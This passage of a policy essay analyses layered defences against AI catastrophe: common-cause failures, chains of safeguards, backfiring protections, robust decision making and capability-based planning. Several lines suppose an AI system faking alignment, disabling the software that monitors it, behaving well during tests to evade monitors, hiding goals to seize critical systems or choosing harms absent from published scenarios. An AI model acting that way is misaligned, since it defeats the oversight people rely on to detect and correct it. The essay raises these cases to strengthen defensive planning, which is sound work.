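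The three layers are also equally valuable only to someone who cares only about extinction. In the example, halving *c* cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10% and the chance of a global one from 2% to 1%. Halving *e* changes neither. Anyone who also wants to avoid disasters that kill millions but not everyone has a reason to favour prevention first and response second.

A hostile AI system, like the asteroid, could make one layer nearly useless. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that an actor trying to kill everyone can anticipate and counter people's survival plans. Remote communities may escape a virus because nobody carries it there, but an AI system trying to kill everyone could search for them. In that case *e* would be close to 100%, and most of the money should go to the earlier layers.

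### One cause, several failures

The formula is correct even when the layers depend on each other, because *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities. For example, *e* is the chance that resilience fails given that prevention and response have already failed. It is a mistake to study each layer separately and multiply the results.

Suppose each of three layers fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that 2 of each layer's 10 percentage points come from a single cause that disables all three at once. This is a common-cause failure. In the remaining 98% of cases, each layer fails independently with a probability of 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2%. The chance that all three fail is:

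0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

The probability that all three layers fail is now 2.05%, about twenty times as high as before, although each layer still fails 10% of the time. The three probabilities in the earlier formula are now 10%, 27% and 77%. Once two layers have failed, the most likely explanation is the shared cause, which would make the third fail too.

| Change to the three layers | Chance that all layers fail |
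|---|---|
| None | 2.05% |
| Halve one layer's other failures | 2.03% |
| Add a fourth layer with the same weakness | 2.00% |
| Halve the shared cause | 1.05% |
| Add a fourth layer that fails half the time but lacks the weakness | 1.03% |
| Add a fourth layer that fails 10% of the time and lacks the weakness | 0.21% |
| Remove the shared cause | 0.05% |

Removing the shared cause reduces the risk more than adding a good independent layer does. A layer without the shared weakness nearly halves the risk even if it fails half the time. No layer with that weakness can bring the risk below 2%, however good it is otherwise.

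A shared cause of failure has to be noticed before anyone can remove it. *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, an International Atomic Energy Agency article by Gil, describes what happened at the Japanese plant after the earthquake of March 2011. The power lines came down, but the reactors shut down as designed. Then the tsunami came over the protective walls and flooded the diesel generators, some of their backup batteries and the systems that would have shown operators what was happening. Three reactors melted down. The agency's recommendations, which the British pro-nuclear group SONE reposted as *IAEA Fukushima Report*, include making the layers of protection independent and diverse enough that one hazard does not challenge them all at once.

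Aviation has had similar surprises. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of backup systems in engineering, describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines when it flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean in 1982. The engines restarted only after the aircraft had descended out of the cloud. The industry had thought a failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

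Identical backups are especially likely to fail together. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its identical backup failed the same way within milliseconds, and the rocket broke up. Engineers try to avoid this by giving the backup a different design. According to Downer, experiments suggest that this is safer than using identical backups, but less safe than full independence would be. Designers with similar training make similar assumptions about normal conditions, so two very different engines, each built to survive a four-pound bird, will both struggle with a twenty-pound swan. Shared maintenance can also make backups fail together. On one Lockheed airliner, the same staff serviced all three engines and left the same oil seals off each.

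*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes failures with a common external cause, such as an ash cloud, from cascades, in which one failure causes the next. For example, in 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. An out-of-control AI agent could start a cascade by disabling the software that monitors it, so that nobody receives the alarm that should trigger the response.

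Layers can also fail together because a separate emergency has weakened them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted flights to another, where congestion forced aircraft to taxi on the runway, and two of them collided. AI-enabled attacks could combine similarly if ransomware shut down hospitals during an engineered pandemic. A government that planned for the two threats separately might rely on the same doctors in both plans.

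### Shared causes in AI

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%, so nine of them add no protection. To see which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai examined which of seven general conditions could make each of seven techniques fail.

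The techniques that companies can adopt most cheaply turned out to be much alike. In one, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the answers they prefer. In another, an AI system does the rating according to written principles. In a third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities advance extremely far or in sudden jumps.
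- Models learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' goals.
- Narrow training, for instance on insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

Two other techniques complement each other better. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a system that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think it could work under most of the conditions in which debate fails, but it might fail if a model develops an early tendency to deceive. Both techniques are vulnerable to dangerous behaviour in new situations, but together they would cover nearly everything else. However,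 Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system trained by debate.

Dung and Mai call these judgements exploratory and give no failure rates for the techniques. Two techniques with the same weakness may also still fail at different times, because the condition only makes failure possible. The paper is also slightly inconsistent. Its summary table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or to collusion between AI systems, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which may fail for other reasons. The paper therefore gives good grounds for doubting that the cheap techniques are independent, but not for quantifying the danger.

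Competitive pressure makes layers of protection more likely to fail together. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe, which is often performance. A company afraid of falling behind may cut several safeguards at once, so layers that look separate disappear for the same reason. It may also prefer techniques with a low safety tax, which share most of their weaknesses. Apart from representation engineering, the two techniques with the fewest clear failures in the summary table are iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for AI systems to solve, and Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Both have a high safety tax. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop these techniques because they are under less pressure to keep up.

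Layers of protection could also fail together because they all rely on developers for information. If a licensing office, an insurer and an emergency team all learn about a model from the company that built it, one misleading report could lead the office to approve the model, the insurer to underprice its coverage and the emergency team to prepare for the wrong incident. The company may have made an honest mistake because its own tests missed the problem. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that holding people to blame for a risk, which should encourage prevention, also gives them a motive to hide it, and that concealment weakens both prevention and response. A whistleblower line or an inspector with direct access to the model could therefore add more protection than a fourth office that reads the same report.

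Defenders may also rely on the same AI models. Each hospital that buys the best available program for spotting intrusions makes a sensible choice, but they may then all miss the same attacks. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a similar result by Kleinberg and Raghavan. A shared rule for scoring applicants or cases can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than less accurate, independent judgements would, because it leads everyone to make the same errors.

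Buying AI models from different companies may not prevent layers of protection from failing together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three developers, on 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture.

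These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had learned nothing from each other or from a common source. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any finding of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement we expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we compare. A government choosing between two intrusion detectors would learn more from checking whether the second catches the attacks that the first misses than from correlating their errors in this way.

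So far the failures have been accidents, but an intelligent opponent can search for a weakness all the layers share. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) observes that this makes guarding a nuclear plant harder than protecting it from natural hazards, since an attacker may think of something the designers did not. The same would be true of an AI system that wanted to escape human control. If it understood its situation well enough, it might behave well during tests, avoid whatever monitors look for and wait until people depended on it. Estimates of how often each safeguard fails by chance would then be a poor guide to how often they all fail together.

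### Backups and chains

The measures discussed so far back each other up, so only one has to work. Other measures form a chain in which every step has to work. To stop a rogue AI agent, a government may have to notice it, find the data centre that hosts it, obtain legal authority and get the operator to shut it down. If each step works 90% of the time and the steps are independent, the chain works only 66% of the time. Four independent backups with the same reliability would all fail together once in 10,000 cases.

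Planners who list the four steps as four layers of protection will therefore badly overestimate their safety. They may also improve the wrong step. If the legal step works only half the time and the other three work 90% of the time, the chain works 36% of the time. Making the other three perfect would raise this to 50%, while bringing the legal step up to 90% would raise it to 66%. Shared causes of failure, which weaken layered protection, make a chain more reliable. If each step worked 90% of the time and all four always failed on the same occasions, the chain would work 90% of the time, compared with 66% if they failed independently.

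To escape human control permanently, an AI system would probably need many abilities at once, including ways to obtain computing power and avoid detection. Defenders might therefore need to block only one of these abilities to prevent this.

Economists have studied what happens when different people or countries are responsible for the parts. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes a weakest-link rule, under which a community's protection is only as great as the smallest contribution, and a best-shot rule, under which it is as great as the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference with a city under attack. The weakest-link rule applies if people build one wall and the enemy can climb over its lowest part, and the best-shot rule applies if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

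Under the best-shot rule, everyone can wait for somebody else to build the high wall, whereas under the weakest-link rule, anyone who leaves a gap lowers their own protection and cannot rely on others to make up for it. Hirshleifer accordingly finds that underprovision is milder under the weakest-link rule, and worse under the best-shot rule, than for goods to which contributions add up. But Varian shows that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more members join if their costs differ, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody whose costs are very high. If all members are identical, their number makes no difference.

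Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applies similar categories to what countries provide for the whole world. Best-shot cases can be easy to provide if the stakes for one country are high enough. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. One successful deflection would save everyone, and a single capable country would gain enough to justify paying the whole cost. Eradicating smallpox, by contrast, required every country to succeed, because the disease could return from any country that still had it.

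AI safety seems to involve both rules. Finding a reliable alignment technique is a best-shot problem, because one laboratory's success could serve everyone if it shared the method. Getting developers to use it is closer to a weakest-link problem, since one developer that rejected the method because of its safety tax might still build a dangerous system. Research money can therefore go to the teams most likely to succeed, while money for adoption should go to the least protected places. For example, a rich country whose DNA suppliers already screen their orders might gain more by paying for screening abroad than by improving its own. AI would follow the weakest-link rule less closely if careful countries could contain a dangerous system built elsewhere, because one careless developer would then matter less.

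### Safeguards that cause accidents

Adding a layer can also create a new danger. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and so may help to cause new kinds of accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the two properties that, in Perrow's theory, make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means the parts can affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor immediately understand. The other is tight coupling, which means a change in one part rapidly affects many others, leaving little time to correct a mistake. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped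 cause the disaster.

An emergency switch that disabled a widely used AI model everywhere could be a safeguard of this type. It would help to contain a model that had gone wrong. But if hospitals, banks and power companies all used the model, a false alarm or an attacker who gained control of the switch could interrupt all of them within a minute. Similarly, each full copy of a model given to an outside team for safety testing is another copy that someone could steal.

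A simple calculation shows how extra protection can increase total risk. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8%. With four, the chance that all engines fail without exploding almost disappears, but twice as many engines might explode, and the total risk rises to about 3.9%. Using more realistic figures, Boeing argued that its 777 was safer with two engines than it would be with more.

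Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, extends the argument to organisations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this might make the sites less secure, for reasons quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A new component can introduce a fault that disables all the others, as an exploding engine does. Similarly, a new guard could be working for the terrorists. Guards also know about each other, so each may do less because they believe somebody else is watching. In the same way, an AI company could test less thoroughly because it expects its regulator to check, while the regulator assumes that the company has tested thoroughly.

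Bunn replied that this is a reason to think carefully about the number of guards but doesn't prove that more guards do harm. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn changed one assumption and let each additional guard reduce everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, six guards are then about 91% effective. A larger force may also stand and fight where a smaller one, expecting to lose, may run away, and a single traitor matters much less among twenty guards than among five. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but its results also depend on assumptions about how guards behave.

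Perrow concluded that societies should not build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be extremely serious. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic because Perrow considers only one remedy, redundancy, which they rank among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, simplify the system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic controllers, for instance, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Designers can also limit the damage without foreseeing its cause, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

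Both groups that doubt the value of many layers can use this argument. Supporters of an international halt want to remove the hazard by not building the most dangerous systems. Supporters of resilience want ways to cope when prevention fails, and can point out that some of these, such as offline hospital records, introduce few new connections that might fail. But redundancy doesn't have to add much complexity. For example, a second laboratory can test the same model in a different way without making the model itself much more complex.

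### False reassurance

A safeguard may work as intended and still leave people no safer, because they take more risks when they feel protected. Sagan cites research finding that laws requiring safety caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings, because parents began to leave the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

Sagan explains the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 in the same way. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, the second a backup in case the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers worried that the unusual cold would stiffen the first seal. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. The cold stiffened both seals. Others blame pressure to launch, or NASA procedures under which risky operations had come to seem acceptable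 unless someone could prove them extremely unsafe. Sagan finds both explanations inadequate, because officials did analyse the danger from the cold that night, and the procedures do not explain why nobody pressed harder for a delay.

AI companies could make the same trade. Suppose a new monitoring system lowers the chance that a release causes a disaster from 2% to 1%. If the company responds by making three such releases instead of one, the total risk rises to about 3%. This can be reasonable, since the extra releases may bring large benefits. But it is a mistake if the company multiplied the failure rates of safeguards that share a weakness and so believes the chance of disaster is one in a million.

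Officials can come to share the confidence of the companies they should be questioning. Gil recounts that before the Fukushima accident, plant operators assumed a disaster of that size was unthinkable, and neither regulators nor the government challenged them. Such confidence is easier to keep when backups lie idle, because they can break without anyone noticing. In 1995 the American aviation regulator criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because its second valve slide was used so rarely that it could fail unnoticed, leaving the aircraft one fault away from disaster. An order to shut down a data centre could be just as unreliable if no official had ever tried to issue one.

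Bunn recommends collecting evidence from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites. Governments could run similar tests for AI by switching off one safeguard in a controlled setting, without telling the people responsible for the next one, to see whether they notice. But guards at nuclear plants know when an exercise is under way and are unlikely to shirk during it, so drills are better at finding broken alarms than at showing whether guards normally pay attention.

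## How can a plan be tested against many possible futures?

A drill can show whether a safeguard works in the emergency its designers imagined, but not how a whole plan would do in a different one. Governments usually plan by gathering evidence, settling on the most likely future and choosing the measures that do best in it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call this "predict-then-act" in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. They think it works well when the predictions are accurate and undisputed. Otherwise people may argue about the forecast instead of about what to do, or choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

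### The influenza plan

From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic topped the UK's national risk register, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", although many people in Britain and abroad had believed in 2019 that it was one of the best-prepared countries in the world. The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with a single type of pandemic. Planners had paid too little attention to what else the country might need, such as a system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that could expand quickly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) added in a statement that nobody had ever properly tested the strategy, which the government virtually abandoned when the virus arrived.

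*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) highlights spread by people without symptoms as a difference between the coronavirus and influenza. Preparations for influenza had not allowed for it. Planners who had considered a disease that spreads this way might have seen the need for mass testing, which would also help against other diseases.

The forecast was reasonable, since a pandemic did come and influenza was a good guess at its cause. One mistake was to fit the plan to the details of that guess. Hallett also blames an overly complex set of institutions, groupthink among advisers and a failure to learn from earlier exercises. Planning for more diseases would not have fixed these problems.

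British planning for AI may have a related weakness. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the risk assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. To apply the second rule to an AI catastrophe, officials must estimate a probability on which experts hardly agree.

### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

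Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Planners first list their goals, options and uncertainties, along with a model linking actions to results. Analysts then run each option through the model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time, and search the results for the conditions that separate failures from successes. Planners use these conditions to revise the option and test it again, or to weigh the difficulty of a revision against the failures it would prevent. They repeat the cycle until they settle on a robust plan.

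Lempert and colleagues describe how this worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California. In 2005 the agency drew up a 25-year plan to meet growing demand, partly by using 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change. RAND later tested it against 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water, the agency's success at recycling and other uncertainties. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its original best estimate.

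The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. That does not mean it had a 60% chance of failing, because nobody had estimated how likely each case was. But the failures had a pattern. Costs were high when three things happened together: rain and snowfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount soaking into the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency could then ask how to prepare for that combination without first having to settle what the climate would do.

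The method can also reverse a conclusion. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a law under which the federal government shares insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied this assumption along with 16 others and found that the result depended most on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses Congress would cover. With the insurance industry's usual estimate of that likelihood, renewal saved taxpayers money at almost any share above zero, so RAND did not have to predict how much a future Congress would pay. Both examples are RAND's accounts of its own work, so they are probably among the method's better results.

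In both cases the analysts had a model that could calculate costs from their assumptions. Engineers know roughly how rain reaches an aquifer, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system would escape control or how companies and governments would react, and people disagree about what that model should be. People who stress-test AI policy therefore tend to use written scenarios and human judgement instead of computer models.

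### Pathways and signposts

The water agency gained most from letting its plan change over time. RAND tested a version with the same early investments in which the agency compared projected supply and demand every five years and took corrective action if the gap passed a preset threshold. Failures fell from about 120 cases to about 30. The version the agency chose added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, and it failed in 25 cases. Adopting every improvement on the list would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out. These figures assume that the agency would act whenever the gap passed the threshold.

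Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method that Haasnoot and colleagues published in 2013, extends the idea to a series of changes. For each measure, planners ask under what conditions it would stop meeting its goal, which other measures could then replace it, and which of those an early decision would rule out. They map the routes from one measure to the next and choose first steps that keep good routes open. They also agree on signposts, observable conditions that trigger a review or a change of plan. A government might begin with voluntary testing of AI models, move to compulsory licensing at one signpost and order a halt to training at another. To keep the halt available, it would have to find out now where the large data centres are.

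A signpost is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites measurements by the AI evaluation organisation METR of the longest software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time. The length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. If the growth was steady, a government that needed a year to prepare for 12-hour tasks would have had to start when models could manage tasks of about 50 minutes. An AI agency would therefore have to act well before the danger was obvious and check its signposts many times a year, whereas a water agency can check its own every five years.

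Signposts also bring back some of the arguments they are supposed to avoid. Mengesha and colleagues warn that people may disagree about where a threshold should lie or whether a model has crossed it, and that such disputes have already obstructed climate negotiations. Planners who rely on signposts are also predicting that there will be a warning, but there might be none if an AI system hid a dangerous ability until it could use it.

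### Five futures for AI policy

*AI Scenarios 2030* is a set of futures that officials can test their policies against. For its first edition, the Government Office for Science chose five major uncertainties and two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Researchers discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate.

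In two of the new scenarios, AI progress slows. Defences mostly keep up in "Slow Burn". In "Open Frontier", open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In another two scenarios, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. People stay involved in most of the work in "Augmented Growth" but not in "Transformation Economy". In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and AIs with hidden goals have gained significant control over critical systems.

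The Government Office for Science does not assign likelihoods to its scenarios. It also leaves British policy out of them, so that officials can add a policy and ask what would change. For example, they could add a rule that the leading developers must test their models before release. In Open Frontier, the rule would miss many of the models that attackers could use. In Take-Off, the United States controls access to the strongest systems, so a British rule would need American cooperation. A system with concealed goals might also pass the tests. Offline hospital records would help in Open Frontier and do at least some good in Take-Off.

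Five scenarios are far fewer than the water agency's 200 cases, and too few to show which combination of conditions would make a policy fail. They also generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, which the Government Office for Science acknowledges may be wrong. Officials who use only these five will therefore not test their plans against a world in which AI is extremely capable but few organisations use it.

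### From scenarios to government capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would need to be able to do in each scenario. They argue that this is easier to work out than the scenario's likelihood. For example, officials can list what it would take to stop a rogue AI agent without knowing how likely one is to escape. American and British emergency planners already derive lists of capabilities from scenarios, but not from a broad set of AI scenarios.

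The choice of scenarios can bias the list. Of the 15 scenarios behind an American list, 12 involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues therefore committed themselves in advance to three either-or distinctions, or axes, for each of four classes of threat, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination:

| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | The AI is in few hands or many; the harm is tangible or intangible; AI systems have or have not begun to improve themselves |
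| Concentration of power | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does; the actor is or is not authorised to use the AI this way; the AI acts alone or a person must approve |
| AI and biology | Intended or not; authorised or not; few hands or many |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or not; few hands or many; the AI acts alone or a person must approve |

Three such distinctions give eight combinations per class, or 32 in all, but the paper gives the total as 28 scenarios and one of its figures covers 29. If several scenarios fitted the same combination, Mengesha and colleagues chose the most severe.

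They define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI model or cutting off computing power, and collected 65. For each capability in each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it because nothing could replace it. Raters also score how much the capability would help (negligibly, partly or decisively) and how much harm its use would do to others (little, significant or severe). They state their reasons before scoring. They assume the government uses the capability at the earliest point when the need has arisen, a well-meaning government would know about it, and the action could still reach its target.

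The ratings do not add up to a single grade. A government instead chooses a decision rule and counts the scenarios in which a capability satisfies it:

| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
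| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | helps at least partly and has no substitute, in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Two coordination capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked first or near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this holds up, a government could start on them before it has settled how much risk it will accept. Coordination did worse under the decisive-only rule because it helps in most crises, but usually only a little. Mobilising institutions satisfied that rule in just 4% of the scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use satisfied it in 32%, more than any other capability.

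The agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it looks because four of the five allow capabilities that help only partly, and so favour the same broadly useful ones. The fifth rule, which has a stricter standard, gave a different answer. That answer is especially relevant to a government that wants a hedge, a measure for the futures in which the others fail. In the pilot, the capabilities needed only in existential scenarios all involved containing computing power, models, systems in use or infrastructure.

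Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities that Mengesha and colleagues rated, with no substitute for any of them, while biological scenarios needed few. When a response needs all 12, having only half of them could be almost useless. Even with all 12 in place, if each independently works 90% of the time, the whole response succeeds only 28% of the time. The researchers also estimated the gap between what each type of scenario demands and what a government could improvise. It was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can handle more of the response.

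All these numbers are provisional. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. They say they consider the ranking tentative. For loss of control, rating the other 52 capabilities could reveal more that are indispensable, or substitutes for some of the 12.

The ranking also depends on which scenarios are included, and adding raters would not change that. Mengesha and colleagues give the scenarios no weights, because weights would bring back the prediction problem, but they recognise that the choice of scenarios then acts as a weighting. Seven of the scenarios threaten human existence, so such outcomes make up about a quarter of every count that covers the full set. Adding ten ordinary cyberattacks to the set could change the ranking even if nothing new had been learned about the risks.

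The method does not show how to divide a budget either. A government may learn that joint action with other countries helps in most scenarios but still not know whether spending its next $10 million on joint action or on containment would prevent more harm. The ratings also assume a generically competent government, so each country would have to check what its own agencies can do.

### Is "good enough" a rational aim?

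Planners can count the futures in which each plan does acceptably well and choose the plan with the highest count, a rule called robust satisficing. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad think its track record is little help in judging whether the rule is sound, because the methods are new and the policies in question play out over decades or longer. The case for the rule therefore has to rest on argument.

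Robust satisficing is attractive mainly because a plan that is best according to one uncertain estimate may be disastrous according to others that fit the evidence equally well. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change does not fix the probabilities, but still advises policymakers to make their best estimate and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad compare using many estimates to consulting a committee whose members each hold a different set of probabilities consistent with the evidence. Broome would have policymakers listen to one member, and a planner who looks only at the worst expected result listens only to the most pessimistic one. A planner who uses robust satisficing considers how many members find a plan acceptable.

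But to say that "more" members or "more" futures favour a plan, someone has to decide how much each counts. If a plan is acceptable in 170 of 200 futures, its score is:

170/200 = 0.85

The share of 200 futures in which a plan gives an acceptable result equals the plan's expected value for someone who gives every future a probability of 1/200 and values acceptable results at 1 and all others at 0. Operations researchers had noticed this equivalence by 1972. Robust satisficing may therefore be a way of maximizing expected value, with equal probabilities that nobody has defended and a crude scale of values. That scale treats all unacceptable results alike, so a plan that leads to extinction in 20 futures scores better than one that leads to unacceptable but modest losses in 30.

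Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that the committee's members may not be rival candidates for the one true set of probabilities, because the evidence is too vague to support any single set. A measure of how many members approve would then not be a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that advocates of robust decision making can consistently say this, since those advocates often describe the true probabilities as "unknown", which implies that they exist. The reply also fails for a count of futures, because exactly one of the futures will come about.

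The probabilities hidden in a count of scenarios matter more for some decisions than for others. If a revised plan succeeds in every future where the old one did, and in some others too, it is at least as good however the futures are weighted. The weights matter when two plans fail in different futures, as a halt to AI training and a resilience programme might. Counting scenarios cannot settle which of those plans is better, because supporters of each can say that the other side counted the wrong scenarios.

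It is also unclear why a planner should accept "good enough" when something better is available. In the economist Herbert Simon's work, settling for a satisfactory option saves the effort of further searching, but that does not explain why someone who already has two plans should ignore the difference between them. A careless reading of the rule would even allow a plan that is worse than its rival in every future, as long as both were acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest avoiding this by treating robustness as a requirement that a plan must meet, then using other criteria to choose among the plans that meet it.

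Voting theory offers a better argument for letting committee members approve more than one plan. Imagine that 60% of a committee prefers a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefers taxes alone. If each member votes for one favourite, the mix wins. But if the mix is split into two versions with different subsidies, each the favourite of 30%, taxes alone win with 40%, although most members still want a mix. If members instead approve every plan they find acceptable, both versions can keep the support of the 60%. Vote splitting is especially likely with policies, because planners can divide almost any policy into slightly different versions.

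This argument works only if "acceptable" means meeting a fixed standard, such as income per person above a certain level. In robust decision making, analysts usually define it by regret, which depends on the best available alternative, so adding one plan to the list can change whether another is acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard for global catastrophes anyway, because if a disaster that made the Earth uninhabitable had become unavoidable, no choice would carry any regret, but the disaster would still be a catastrophe. They draw no firm conclusion about the rule, partly because other voting methods that need no threshold might be even better.

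### Recovering the probabilities

Some researchers think planners have given up on probabilities too early. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that two separate groups produce them. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that has never happened. Insurance underwriters then estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. The agency combines these estimates with figures for past catastrophes, publishes the result and starts another story.

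The model behind the proposal sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined and those nobody has thought of. Each story moves one event from the last group to the second. An imagined event with frequency λ and average loss ξ adds λ × ξ to the expected loss per year, so a scenario with a 1% annual chance and a cost of $100 billion adds $1 billion. An analyst who does not go through this process might still notice such a scenario with probability π. On average, the analyst then underestimates the loss by:

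(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If π is 30%, the shortfall is $700 million a year. This is how much the analyst leaves out if the underwriters' estimate is right. The formula cannot test that estimate, because it measures the shortfall against it.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "reality check" on underwriters' estimates of AI catastrophes until one happens, whereas an underwriter who misjudges wind damage soon finds out from a storm. They allow for random errors in the estimated losses, which make the result less precise but don't bias it. Errors shared by all the underwriters could bias it in either direction. The basic model also assumes that catastrophes occur independently, but a newly discovered software flaw could lead to a series of attacks, and a damaged power grid could disrupt financial markets. A hostile AI system might read the published stories and choose a kind of harm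 that is not in them. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that some stories should stay secret, though this would make it harder to pool knowledge.

The process is expected to calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. The people who write the story do not estimate its likelihood, so underwriters can judge that a terrifying story is almost impossible.

Carpenter's essay on the American terrorism-insurance programme offers evidence that insurers can do part of this testing. The Treasury has run 11 scenario exercises, called data calls, and has required all but the smallest relevant insurers to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider. The scenario specifies the coordinates of the crash and how soon the cloud service returns. In another modelled case, an attack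 on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. The whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year, which is cheap even if an AI version would have to be much larger.

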